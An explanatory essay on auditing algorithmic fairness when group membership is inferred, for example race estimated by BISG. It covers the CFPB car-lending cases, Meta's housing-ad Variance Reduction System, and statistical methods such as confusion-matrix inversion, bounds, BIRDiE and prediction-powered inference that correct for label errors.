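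Other critics attacked the labels themselves. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee used the words "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report on the CFPB's car-lending cases. Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that the agency could not know which of Ally's borrowers belonged to a minority, and so could not know whom Ally had harmed. He expected the agency's letters to reach many people who were not Black, Hispanic or Asian.

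Craig's objection is much stronger against the payments than against the finding of a gap. An average can be roughly right even when many of the individual guesses behind it are wrong, but each check depends on a single guess. Suppose an agency had wanted to compensate the Hispanic applicants in the CFPB's mortgage sample and had mailed a check to everyone with a BISG probability of being Hispanic of at least 80%. It would have mailed 8,314 checks, 1,084 of them (13%) to people who did not report being Hispanic. It would also have missed 3,843 of the 11,073 applicants who did (35%). Asking recipients to confirm their race before they are paid would catch many of the wrong payments, but it would not find the people who were never contacted.

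In 2018 Congress voided the CFPB's guidance on this kind of car lending. The vote settled a policy dispute but left open whether the estimated gap at Ally was too large or too small, which nobody could check without the borrowers' self-reported race.

### What the law still asks for

The Ally case was based on the effects of a pricing policy and did not require proof that anyone had intended to discriminate. The CFPB's 2026 rule, which took effect on July 21, ended claims of that kind under Regulation B. Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal, and an unexplained gap between groups can be the first sign of it, so estimates of race still have some use in detecting it.

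The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on a policy's effects. Since mortgage lenders already collect applicants' race, inference matters more for other businesses that the Act covers, such as advertising platforms and home insurers.

Colorado has come closest to writing inferred labels into insurance regulation. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft testing rule, which Colorado has not adopted. It would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and compare approval rates and premiums between groups. If a difference was statistically significant and at least 5%, the insurer would have to test which variables in its model contributed to it. The inferred labels would only trigger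 further investigation, which is the use their defenders can justify most easily.

### Meta's housing ads

Meta has gone further and used estimated race to change what a system does. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see a housing ad relied partly on protected attributes. The two sides settled within days. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

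The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by the number of ads they saw. The actual audience is the people who were shown this ad, weighted by how often they saw it. Users state their own sex in their profiles. For race, Meta runs BISG on surnames and zip codes and assigns people to a group at a 50% cut-off. The settlement then defines

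variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the actual audience|

where the sum runs over White, Hispanic, African American and other users. This is not variance in the usual statistical sense. It is the smallest fraction of ad views that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. If the eligible audience is 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and the actual audience is 61%, 17%, 12% and 10%, the variance is half of 6 + 3 + 3 + 0, or 6%.

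Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system acts on this number. Ads compete in an auction each time a user opens a page, and Meta normally bids on the advertiser's behalf. As a housing ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures its variance and raises or lowers the bid for the next viewer to bring the audiences closer together. The part of the system that adjusts the bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's estimated race. It has learned from past ads which adjustments tend to help.

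Meta also adds random noise to the group counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one user's estimated race from the totals. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) presents this as a way to make ads fairer while respecting privacy. Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise protects much, because anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can run BISG.

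### What the reviewer checked

The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is below 10% or below 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays and the Justice Department approved, checks the results every four months. The March 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* covers the last four months of 2023, and the October 2024 edition covers May to August 2024. Meta met every target in both periods. These are the results for estimated race:

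| Ads | Variance | Target coverage | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 views | Up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 views | Up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 views | Up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 views | Up to 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from group totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and got the same answers. It had no user-level data from real ads, so it simulated 10 million users and 10,000 ads and ran them through both Meta's process and its own. The two versions of BISG put almost exactly the same number of people in each group. When Guidehouse counted every real ad with undersized samples or inconsistent totals as a failure, the mid-2024 figure in the first row of the table fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%.

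In the invented data, the results also depended heavily on Meta's design choices. Over 30 runs with identical ad views, the privacy noise made one ad's variance range from 3.1% to 14.1%, although the average over all ads hardly changed. Raising the BISG cut-off from 50% to 60% lowered coverage at the 5% level by 1.9 points for ads with at least 300 views. Meta had exceeded the corresponding target by only 2.0 points in late 2023. Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off as best practice and cited the CFPB's 2014 paper among its sources, but the CFPB used probabilities and warned that cut-offs can shrink estimated differences.

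These checks confirm that Meta calculated estimated race correctly, but they don't test whether the estimates match the race that users would report. The intervention and the compliance test both use BISG, so an error in BISG can go undetected. Suppose Black users make up 20% of an ad's eligible audience, and BISG labels 60% of them Black and 40% White. It also labels 2.5% of White users Black, so 14% of the audience is labeled Black. If VRS delivers exactly 14% of the ad's views to people with that label, the measured variance is zero. But the delivery algorithm might favor White users among the people labeled White, so that the Black users in that group get 3% of all views even though they are 8% of the audience. If Black users labeled Black get 12% of views, matching their share of the audience, Black users overall would get 15% of views instead of 20%. Neither Meta nor Guidehouse could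 detect this true variance of 5 percentage points.

Imana and colleagues offer some evidence that this did not happen on a large scale. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose race appears in the state's voter file, taking Black voters from one set of media markets and White voters from another. Meta tells advertisers where an ad ran, so the researchers could use location to determine the race of the people who saw it. They then ran pairs of identical ads, one with VRS and one without. VRS reduced variance. When it was used, Black users received on average 42% of the views, close to their estimated 43% share of the audience that Meta had matched to real accounts. The test covered only one state and used specially built audiences, but it checked VRS without relying on BISG.

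The same experiment found that ads with VRS reached fewer different people for the same money. The settlement counts views rather than people, so even with perfect labels, Meta could meet a target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users, or by cutting delivery to the group that was getting more.

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Meta also voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). It is unclear whether Meta has kept using the system for any of these ads since the oversight was due to end.

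### When a correction built on wrong labels still helps

Intervening with bad labels could leave people worse off than not intervening. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, work out when one standard method avoids this. Equalized odds means that two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The method, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, leaves the trained model alone and randomly changes some of its decisions. For each combination of a person's group and the model's original decision, it sets a probability of a final positive decision. It chooses the four probabilities that equalize the rates with the fewest errors.

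In their analysis, inferred labels come in only when the analyst calculates the four probabilities. When the method is applied to a new person, it uses that person's true group. An employer might be in this position if it had to guess the sex of past applicants but could ask new ones. The three researchers prove that neither gap can grow if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and the same true outcome, the inferred label is unrelated to the model's decision.
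- For each true outcome, the predictor's error rates in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither rate is itself 100%.

If the error rates add up to less than 100%, any existing gap will shrink. This second condition is easy to meet, since even a predictor that is wrong 40% of the time in both groups meets it. The first condition is a stricter form of the outcome-independence described in the previous section, because it must hold separately for people who merit a positive decision and people who don't.

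Suppose a lender's applicants fall into two equally large groups, A and B, and half of each group would repay. The lender's model approves 80% of the A applicants who would repay and 60% of the B applicants who would. In both groups, it approves 20% of those who would not repay, so the false positive rates are already equal, and they stay equal in every row below.

| Labels used to set up the correction | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap |
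|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| All correct | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 20% wrong, unrelated to decisions | 67.1% | 60% | 7.1 points |
| 40% wrong, unrelated to decisions | 75.4% | 60% | 15.4 points |
| 20% wrong, following decisions | 80% | 46.7% | 33.3 points |

Random errors in the group labels make the model look fairer than it is, so the method corrects it too little. The model then makes fewer mistakes than it would after a correction with true labels. It is wrong about 25% of applicants before the correction, 30% after a correction with true labels, and 28% after one with 20% of labels wrong. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern prove that in balanced cases like this one, noisy labels never produce more mistakes than true labels do.

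In the last row, the labels are as accurate as in the third, but the errors among people who would repay depend on the model's decisions. Suppose there are 100 such applicants in each group, and the model approves 80 from A and 60 from B. The predictor mislabels 20 of the approved A applicants as B and 20 of the rejected B applicants as A. As a result, 60 of the 100 people labeled A are approved, compared with 80 of the 100 labeled B. The model therefore appears to favor B, so the method cuts approvals for B and widens the actual gap between the groups.

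Independence is plausible when the attribute predictor and the target model use unrelated information. One suggested example is predicting race from surname and creditworthiness from income. BISG is a worse fit because it also uses addresses, and people in richer areas tend to have higher incomes even within the same racial group. A dialect predictor that uses the same posts as a moderation model is an even worse fit.

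Their experiments agree with the theory. In survey data on 1,885 people, they guessed sex from two personality scores, with a 40% error rate, and used the guesses to correct a model that predicted drug use from other information. For amphetamines, the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attributed this to the small sample, since correcting with true labels also raised the gap. When they broke the independence condition on a census dataset about income, by restricting label errors to people the target model had misclassified, the gap rose sharply even at moderate error rates.

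The guarantee covers two groups and assumes that the true group is known whenever the corrected model makes a decision. Meta has only estimates of race, both when it measures an ad's audience and when it adjusts the bids, and most lenders would also have only estimates. The researchers leave that case to future work.

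## The case for correcting measurements for prediction error

An auditor who knows how an attribute predictor errs can correct a measured gap between groups for those errors. Label errors distort the gap in ways that follow simple arithmetic, and several teams have built audits that reverse this arithmetic to estimate the true gap. The audits differ mainly in what they assume about the errors. The simplest corrections need very little data but make a strong assumption. An auditor who doubts it can accept a range instead of a single number, make a different assumption, or collect some true labels.

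### Inverting the confusion matrix

In the example with 10,000 users, the moderation model flags 25.6% of the people labeled A and 11.5% of those labeled B. Suppose the auditor also has the confusion matrix, and so knows that 77.8% of the people labeled A are really in A, as are 7.3% of those labeled B. If the errors are outcome-independent, two equations connect the true rates, r(A) and r(B), to the measured ones:

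0.778 × r(A) + 0.222 × r(B) = 25.6%

0.073 × r(A) + 0.927 × r(B) = 11.5%

Solving these equations gives the true rates, 30% for A and 10% for B. With only two groups, the auditor can instead divide the measured gap of 14.1 points by the difference between the two shares of true A members, 77.8% − 7.3% = 70.5%. The result is 14.1 ÷ 0.705 = 20 points. With more groups, there is one equation per group, and a computer solves them by inverting the matrix of shares.

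These shares have to describe the population under audit. At the second site in the earlier example, only 5% of users are in A, and the measured gap is 8.2 points. Dividing that by the first site's 0.705 gives 11.6 points, far below the true gap of 20. But the predictor has the same error rates at both sites, labeling 70% of A users and 5% of B users as A. It labels 8.25% of all users at the second site as A, so the true share of A users must be (8.25 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5) = 5%. The auditor can use that share to rebuild the second site's confusion matrix, calculate the correct divisor of 0.408, and recover the 20-point gap.

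The correction fails if the errors depend on the outcome. When people labeled A get extra flags, the measured gap is 22.5 points, and dividing by 0.705 raises it to 31.9, which increases the error from 2.5 points to 11.9. When people labeled A get fewer flags, the correction raises the measured gap from 6.8 to 9.6 points, which is still less than half the true gap of 20.

Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, prove that an auditor who has only inferred labels and outcomes cannot always tell a fair ranking from an unfair one. Suppose the ranking is a list of job applicants. In one situation, an applicant's score has nothing to do with their group, and the predictor gives everyone in the top half of the list one label and everyone in the bottom half the other. In a second situation, every member of one group outranks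 every member of the other, and the predictor is always right. The auditor sees the same list with the same labels both times, although the first ranking is perfectly fair and the second is as unfair as possible.

Any correction therefore depends on an assumption, and different assumptions can move the estimate in opposite directions. If the label is unrelated to the outcome within each true group, the measured gap is too small and the auditor should divide, as above. If the true group is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same label, the measured gap is too large and the auditor should multiply it by 1 − p − q, where p and q are the predictor's error rates in the two groups. The second assumption could hold if the audited system used the inferred label to make its decisions. In the 10,000-person example, with error rates of 5% and 30%, a measured gap of 14.1 points becomes 20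 points under the first assumption and 9.2 under the second.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested the first assumption on 209,000 authors ranked by their number of fans on the book site Goodreads, and on 2,900 English and German footballers ranked by market value. They predicted the authors' gender from first names with 90% accuracy and the players' nationality from surnames with 77% accuracy. The corrected estimates were much closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. These are favorable cases, since an author's name is unlikely to be strongly related to popularity once gender is known. The researchers could also check the assumption statistically because they knew everyone's true group, which an auditor in the field would not know.

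Even when the assumption holds, the correction is unstable if the predictor is poor. In simulations with one error rate fixed at 30%, the corrected estimates became more scattered as the other rate approached 70%. At exactly 70%, the formula divides by zero because members of both groups are equally likely to get a given label. Below 70%, a larger sample can offset the noise. The predictor with the highest overall accuracy does not always give the best measurement.

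### Group shares in generated images

The same formula that gave the share of A users at the second site can also measure bias in image generators. A developer may want to know what share of the faces a generator produces are women, and usually has a classifier count them. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, correct this count with a method they call CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement:

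corrected share of women = (share of images labeled female − share of men labeled female) ÷ (share of women labeled female − share of men labeled female)

To test CLEAM, researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The workers labeled 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, as women. A classifier that was right about 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, or about 97% on average, estimated the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. CLEAM corrects the estimate to (61.0 − 1.7) ÷ (94.7 − 1.7) = 63.8%, which reduces the error to 0.62%. With a classifier that was 86% accurate, CLEAM reduced the error from 17.1% to 0.9%.

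Even a highly accurate classifier can misestimate the share of a rare group. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, 18.6% of the faces were women, and a classifier with nearly 99% accuracy gave an estimate of 20.3%, a relative error of 9.1%. It mislabeled only 2.5% of men, but there were so many men that these errors noticeably inflated the count of women. Correcting for the classifier's errors with CLEAM brought the estimate to 18.7%.

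The 4.98% error is larger than some of the improvements reported in the field. One method for making generators fairer had a reported relative improvement of 2.35% for gender, and two later methods had reported further improvements of 0.32% and 0.75% over it. These improvements may still be real, because a classifier makes similar errors on the two generators being compared, and much of the error cancels. The comparison is least reliable for generators that are nearly balanced. By the formula above, if 51.9% of a generator's faces were women, the 97% accurate classifier would give a measurement of 50%, and any real improvement would then make the generator appear less balanced.

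CLEAM needs the classifier's accuracy on generated images, but developers normally measure it on real photographs. If the classifier recognized 94.7% of women in photographs but only 90% in StyleGAN2's images, CLEAM would estimate that 61.0% of the images show women instead of 64.2%, and a developer could not detect the error from the result. Teo and colleagues used their hand labels to check and found that accuracy on photographs was a good approximation for the generators they tested. A developer would need to repeat the check for a generator with a different style. CLEAM estimates only how many images belong to each group, not whether a target model treats groups differently, so it avoids the problem of classifier errors that are correlated with an outcome.

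### Audits that see only totals

People outside a company often cannot see individual outcomes. An advertiser on a social network learns how many people saw an ad and roughly where they were, but not who they were. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) adapts the correction to this situation.

Their auditor uploads a list with equal numbers of people labeled Black and labeled White, then runs two ads targeting that list at the same time. The auditor suspects the platform will steer one ad away from Black users, and the other ad is neutral. Rival advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads alike, so if the ads reach different audiences, the platform's algorithm is the likely cause. The *skew* is the Black share of the neutral ad's viewers minus the Black share of the other ad's viewers.

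BISG labels make this difficult. The researchers applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with the 50% cut-off that Meta uses. Of the people labeled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labeled White, 14% were Black.

Suppose the list has 5,000 people with each label, and the platform shows the first ad to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of everyone else. It shows the neutral ad to 6.5% of both groups. If the labels were correct, Black users would be 40% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the neutral ad's, a skew of 10 points. With the North Carolina error rates, people labeled Black are 46.7% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the neutral ad's. The skew appears to be 3.3 points, too small to be statistically significant with about 650 viewers per ad.

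Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, label errors always shrink a real skew and never create one where none exists. In their simulations with 10,000 people, auditors who ignored these errors missed a wide range of skews that they would have detected with true labels. The missed skews ranged from the platform showing the ad to 6.0% of Black users and 7.0% of White users to showing it to 4.8% and 8.2%. This range narrowed with larger audiences and with stricter BISG cut-offs, although a stricter cut-off leaves fewer people to include in the audience.

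The correction uses the two totals that the platform reports for the first ad, one for each label. These give the auditor two equations with two unknowns, the delivery rates to Black and White users. Solving them recovers 5.2% and 7.8% in the example. The auditor then estimates how many Black and White people saw each ad and repeats the significance test on those estimates. In the simulations, the corrected test detected the skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

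The improved sensitivity is somewhat suspect, however. In the example, the test statistic rises from about 1.2 to about 3.3, well past the usual threshold of 1.64, although the auditor has collected no new data. It rises because the test treats the estimated numbers of Black and White viewers as if the auditor had counted them. The correction magnifies chance differences along with real ones, and the test does not allow for that. With these error rates and this audience, a platform with no skew would fail the corrected test more than one time in five, instead of the intended one in twenty. Imana and colleagues model only the expected error and leave its variance to future work. Until the test accounts for that variance, the correction is better suited to estimating the size of a skew than to proving that there is one.

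The equations also assume that the platform responds to a person's true race and not to the information used to infer it. If an algorithm steers ads by neighborhood, it will treat Black users in heavily Black areas, whom BISG tends to label correctly, differently from Black users elsewhere. The labeling errors then depend on the outcome, and the equations no longer give the right rates.

### Reporting a range

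Auditors who do not want to rely on any assumption about the errors can calculate every gap that is compatible with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to do this with two datasets. The lender's dataset contains surnames, addresses and decisions. The other, such as the census, shows how race varies with surname and address. Neither dataset links an individual's race to that person's loan decision.

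Suppose that 60% of the applicants in one area belong to group A and the rest to group B, and that the lender approves 50% of all applicants there. The auditor does not know how many of the approved applicants are in A. They could make up as little as 10% of all applicants, in which case the approval rate is 16.7% for A and 100% for B. They could also make up as much as 50% of all applicants, in which case the rates are 83.3% and 0%. The figures for this area are therefore consistent with a gap of about 83 points in either direction.

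In general, the share of people who are both in A and approved lies between these limits:

lowest = the larger of 0 and (share in A + share approved − 1)

highest = the smaller of the share in A and the share approved

The auditor calculates both limits for each combination of surname and area. Adding up the lower limits over the whole population gives one end of the range for the gap, and adding up the upper limits gives the other. For two groups, Kallus and colleagues prove that this range contains exactly the gaps that fit the data. Collecting more records of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not shrink the range to a single value, so any single estimate from such data relies on a further assumption.

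The range is narrow only if the information the two datasets share, such as surname and address, nearly determines either a person's group or the decision about them. In the earlier example of a lender who approves everyone in one neighborhood and nobody in the other, the neighborhood completely determines the decision, so the range shrinks to the true gap of 40 points. Kallus and colleagues found narrow ranges in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race very well. They found wide ranges in mortgage lending, where they used location and income. Assuming that the unknown rates change smoothly with income narrowed the income-based range only slightly.

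For the 10,000 users, the range is −13.8 to 48.8 points, so the auditor could not tell which group the model flags more often. The true gap may still fall outside this range if the group probabilities are wrong for the people being audited.

Elzayn and colleagues obtain narrower ranges by adding a small sample of people whose true group is known. They calculate the gap in two ways and look for conditions under which the truth must lie between them. One is the weighted gap, which counts each person fractionally. The other is the slope of a straight line fitted to people's outcomes against their probabilities of being in the group, which estimates how much the rate would change as the probability went from 0 to 1. Its error is:

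slope = true gap + average covariance of probability and outcome among people in the same true group ÷ variance of probability

If the errors are independent of the outcome, the covariance is zero and the slope is exact. In the 10,000-person example, which has only two probability values, calculating the slope is the same as dividing by 0.705.

The weighted gap also has a covariance term, but it is subtracted and compares members and non-members who have the same probability. If the two covariances have the same sign, one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the true gap lies between them. In lending, both covariances are plausibly negative. A Black applicant may be less likely to get a loan than a White applicant with the same surname and area, and a Black applicant in a heavily Black area may be less likely to get one than a Black applicant elsewhere.

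The table applies these methods to the three versions of the example. The true gap is 20 points in each.

| Errors | Measured gap | Weighted gap | Slope | Range by the method of Kallus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the outcome | 14.1 | 9.2 | 20.0 | −13.8 to 48.8 |
| People labeled A get more flags | 22.5 | 14.6 | 31.9 | −6.0 to 56.5 |
| People labeled A get fewer flags | 6.8 | 4.4 | 9.6 | −17.5 to 42.0 |

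In the second row, the true gap lies between the weighted gap and the slope, and that range is much narrower than the one in the last column. In the third row, both estimates are too low. Group A members still get more flags than others with the same label, but within each true group, people labeled A get fewer flags than people labeled B. The two covariances therefore have opposite signs, and the true gap can fall outside the range between the two estimates. The auditor checks whether the signs match using the sample with true labels.

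Elzayn and colleagues tested the approach on voter files from six southern states that record self-reported race. They trained a model to predict who voted in 2016, then estimated its gaps between Black and other voters in samples of 150,000 people, using the true race of only 1,500 of them. After allowing for sampling error, the estimated range contained the true gap in every state for all three measures tested (demographic parity, true positive rates and false positive rates). The range nearly always showed which group had the higher rate. It was on average 3.8 times narrower than the range from Kallus and colleagues' method, which consistently ran from about −50 to 50 points.

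The approach grew out of a study of US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race, so a team of academic and government researchers estimated it with BISG to test whether the agency audits Black taxpayers at a higher rate than other taxpayers. They matched some taxpayers to voter registration records that include race (Elzayn and colleagues describe the matching), and used a special case of the same two-sided bound on the gap in audit rates. A fairness auditor can therefore sometimes get true labels without asking anyone for them. But registered voters may differ from other taxpayers, and if the signs of the covariances differ too, a check on matched taxpayers can wrongly suggest that the bound holds for everyone.

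### Surnames as instruments

BISG labels often violate outcome-independence because they depend on address, which is also related to the outcome. McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), avoids this problem by comparing people within the same area and relying only on differences between surnames.

BIRDiE treats surname as an instrument for race, which in statistics means a variable that is related to race but affects the outcome only through race. The method requires surname to be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics.

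Suppose two surnames are equally common among loan applicants in one area. Of the people with the first surname, 90% are Black and the lender approves 44%. Of those with the second, 20% are Black and the lender approves 72%. Everyone else is White. If surname matters only because of race, then:

0.9 × Black rate + 0.1 × White rate = 44%

0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × White rate = 72%

The solution is 40% for Black applicants and 80% for White applicants, a gap of 40 points. The weighted estimator would give 49% and 69%, a gap of 20 points.

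Real data have thousands of surnames, which provide far more equations than unknowns, though many involve only a few people. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model to all of them at once. It starts with provisional approval rates for each race and uses them to update each person's probabilities:

P(race | surname, area, outcome) ∝ P(race | surname, area) × P(outcome | race, area)

With the rates above, the estimated chance that an approved applicant with the first surname is Black falls from 90% to 82%, because approval is less common among Black applicants. The algorithm recalculates the approval rates with these updated probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The analyst needs only the BISG probabilities and the outcomes, not true labels.

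McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, where Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. The weighted estimator gave a gap of 24.1 points. BIRDiE, using the same BISG probabilities, gave a gap of 48.5 points, so its error was 80% smaller. They then applied BIRDiE to US tax records to estimate who claims the home mortgage interest deduction. Black and Hispanic taxpayers claimed it much less often than White and Asian taxpayers, and differences in home ownership alone could not explain the gap.

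In more recent work, Chasalow and colleagues adopt BIRDiE's assumption, which they say is often more credible than the one behind the weighted estimator. They use BIRDiE to test probabilities they compute from lists of names typical of each group. On voter files from Florida and North Carolina, these probabilities work as well as standard BISG. Chasalow and colleagues also estimate religious sect in Lebanon, which extends the approach beyond race in the United States.

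The assumption is wrong if the decision-maker reacts to the name itself. A manager who reads paper applications and rejects names that sound Black will treat two Black applicants differently if only one has such a surname. In that case the weighted estimator's assumption may be more plausible, because the manager can see the name but not the applicant's race. An auditor therefore has to know something about how people or models reach their decisions before choosing between the two.

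A subtler problem is that surnames can predict income even within a broad racial category. The census puts people of Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese descent in a single Asian group, although their surnames, incomes and places of residence differ. Among people known to be Asian, the surname Gupta still suggests Indian ancestry and so a higher income. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses extra information about which names belong to which ethnic groups.

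BIRDiE also needs accurate race probabilities as input and careful handling of location. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* presents a related regression method that can give wrong estimates when location directly affects approval. The paper suggests either estimating rates by area and then combining them, as BIRDiE does, or dropping location and predicting race from surname alone. Estimates based on surname alone still approach the correct answer as the sample grows, but they are noisier.

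### Paying for some true labels

An auditor who can obtain true labels for a random sample doesn't need any of these assumptions, because they can compare the groups within the sample. But the estimate can be imprecise. With 1,250 randomly chosen users from the 10,000-person example, about 250 would be in group A, and the estimated gap would have a margin of error of about six points.

Inferred labels can reduce this margin without adding bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, calculates a figure from predictions for everyone, then corrects it by the average error of those predictions in the sample with true labels:

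corrected figure = figure from predictions for everyone + (figure from true labels in the sample − figure from predictions in the sample)

Take the version of the example in which people labeled A get more flags, where inverting the confusion matrix gave 31.9 points. The predictor labels 18% of all users as A, and 5.84% of all users are both labeled A and flagged. Suppose the sample of 1,250 mirrors the site. It has 250 true A users, but the predictor labels only 225 people A. It has 75 flagged users who are truly in A, and 73 flagged users with the label A. The corrections are then:

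share in A = 18% + (250 − 225) ÷ 1,250 = 20%

share in A and flagged = 5.84% + (75 − 73) ÷ 1,250 = 6%

The true rate for A is therefore 6 ÷ 20 = 30%. The same steps give 10% for B, so the gap is 20 points. The auditor doesn't have to assume anything about why the predictor makes errors. In this example, the margin of error is about 4.3 points instead of six. The auditor would otherwise need about twice as many true labels to get that margin. A poor predictor reduces the number of labels needed only slightly, and subtracting its errors in full can even add noise, so an auditor may want to give its predictions less weight.

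Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, report a similar saving in a real audit, but they fill in a different missing variable. They know each patient's group, but for most patients they don't know whether the patient has the condition that the target model is meant to detect. To find out, clinicians may have to spend up to ten minutes reading each hospital discharge summary.

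The Infairness method fits a separate regression in each group to predict missing outcomes from the target model's scores and other information, such as age and type of insurance. It then calculates the gaps from the predicted outcomes of the unlabeled patients. The regression always includes the target model's score and its yes-or-no decision. As a result, the predictions match the true outcomes on average, both among patients the target model flags and among those it does not, so the estimated gaps are accurate in large samples even if the regression otherwise fits the data poorly.

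The audit covered a model that detects depression from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Clinicians had labeled 872 patients with their true diagnosis, and another 28,766 patients were unlabeled. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5% compared with using the labeled patients alone, so an auditor could reach the same precision with 43.5% fewer labels. Neither approach found a statistically significant gap in true or false positive rates.

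An older method in their comparison lacks this safeguard and assumes that the model's scores follow a particular statistical distribution. In a simulation where the scores did not follow that distribution, the method's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value.

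Both prediction-powered inference and Infairness depend on how the auditor chooses the people with true labels. Gao and Gronsbell assume a simple random sample, and note that an auditor who samples some patients more often than others must reweight the results. Reweighting works only if the auditor knows what made a label more likely to be available. Suppose that in the 10,000-person example, A users who have had posts flagged are half as likely as other A users to reveal their group. The true flagging rate for A is 30%, but among the A users who reveal their group it is 15 ÷ 85, or 17.6%. The corrected estimate would keep this bias, and its margin of error would not account for it. Small groups are also a problem. In a simulation with only 100 labels, about 40 of them from the smaller group, Infairness's confidence intervals contained the true gap less often than they should have, though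 competing methods did no better.

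## The case for training methods that tolerate wrong or missing labels

Correcting the measurement of a gap does not change the target model. A site that uses its confusion matrix to recover a true gap of 20 points still has to shrink that gap, and it has only inferred group labels to train on. Some researchers have therefore developed training methods that allow for errors in the inferred labels or use no group labels at all.

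### Tightening the limit

One common debiasing method searches during training for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays below a tolerance τ, such as five percentage points. With inferred labels, it can check only the measured gap, which is smaller than the true gap when there are two groups and the label errors don't depend on the outcome.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, show that a developer can fix this by shrinking the tolerance in the same proportion. If c is the fraction of the true gap that remains in the measured one, then

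true gap ≤ τ exactly when measured gap ≤ τ × c

In the example with 10,000 users, c is 0.705. To keep the true gap to at most 5 points, a site must train with a limit of 3.5 points. If it trains with a limit of 5, the true gap could be as large as 7.1 points. A limit of zero needs no adjustment, although noisier labels mean the site needs more data to be sure the gap is zero.

The same rule works for true and false positive rates if the developer calculates c from the relevant cases only, but the resulting limit can be too strict to be practical. In the earlier dataset where nearly all the A posts were toxic, only 14 of the 109 harmless posts labeled A were by A authors, and c is 0.125. To keep the true gap in false positive rates below 5 points, the measured gap would have to stay below 0.6 points, yet a single post among those 109 changes the measured rate by 0.9 points.

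Lamy and colleagues tested the adjustment on COMPAS, a widely used dataset about which convicted people reoffend. They flipped 15% of the race labels at random, then trained with the adjusted limit. The true gap was close to the intended one, while training with the unadjusted limit produced a clearly larger one. Trying to repair the labels before training reduced accuracy much more than adjusting the limit did. In a second test, on law school records, the adjustment still worked when the estimated error rate was somewhat wrong.

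Because the researchers added these errors at random, the errors were certain to be outcome-independent. The same is true when a data publisher scrambles some group labels to protect privacy and announces the error rate, a use that Lamy and colleagues suggest. An attribute predictor's errors, however, may depend on the outcome. In the version of the example where people labeled A get fewer flags, the measured gap is only 34% of the true gap. If that proportion still held after training, a measured gap of 3.5 points would mean a true gap of about 10. The paper leaves errors that vary from person to person, and attributes with more than two groups, to future work.

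### Several groups at once

In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020) also assume random errors with known rates, but they allow any number of groups. For each candidate model, their algorithm inverts the confusion matrix to estimate a rate, such as the approval rate, in every true group. It accepts the model only if the lowest estimated rate is at least a set fraction of the highest. If that fraction is 0.8, approval rates of 40% and 50% would pass, but rates of 4% and 8% would fail, although they are only four points apart.

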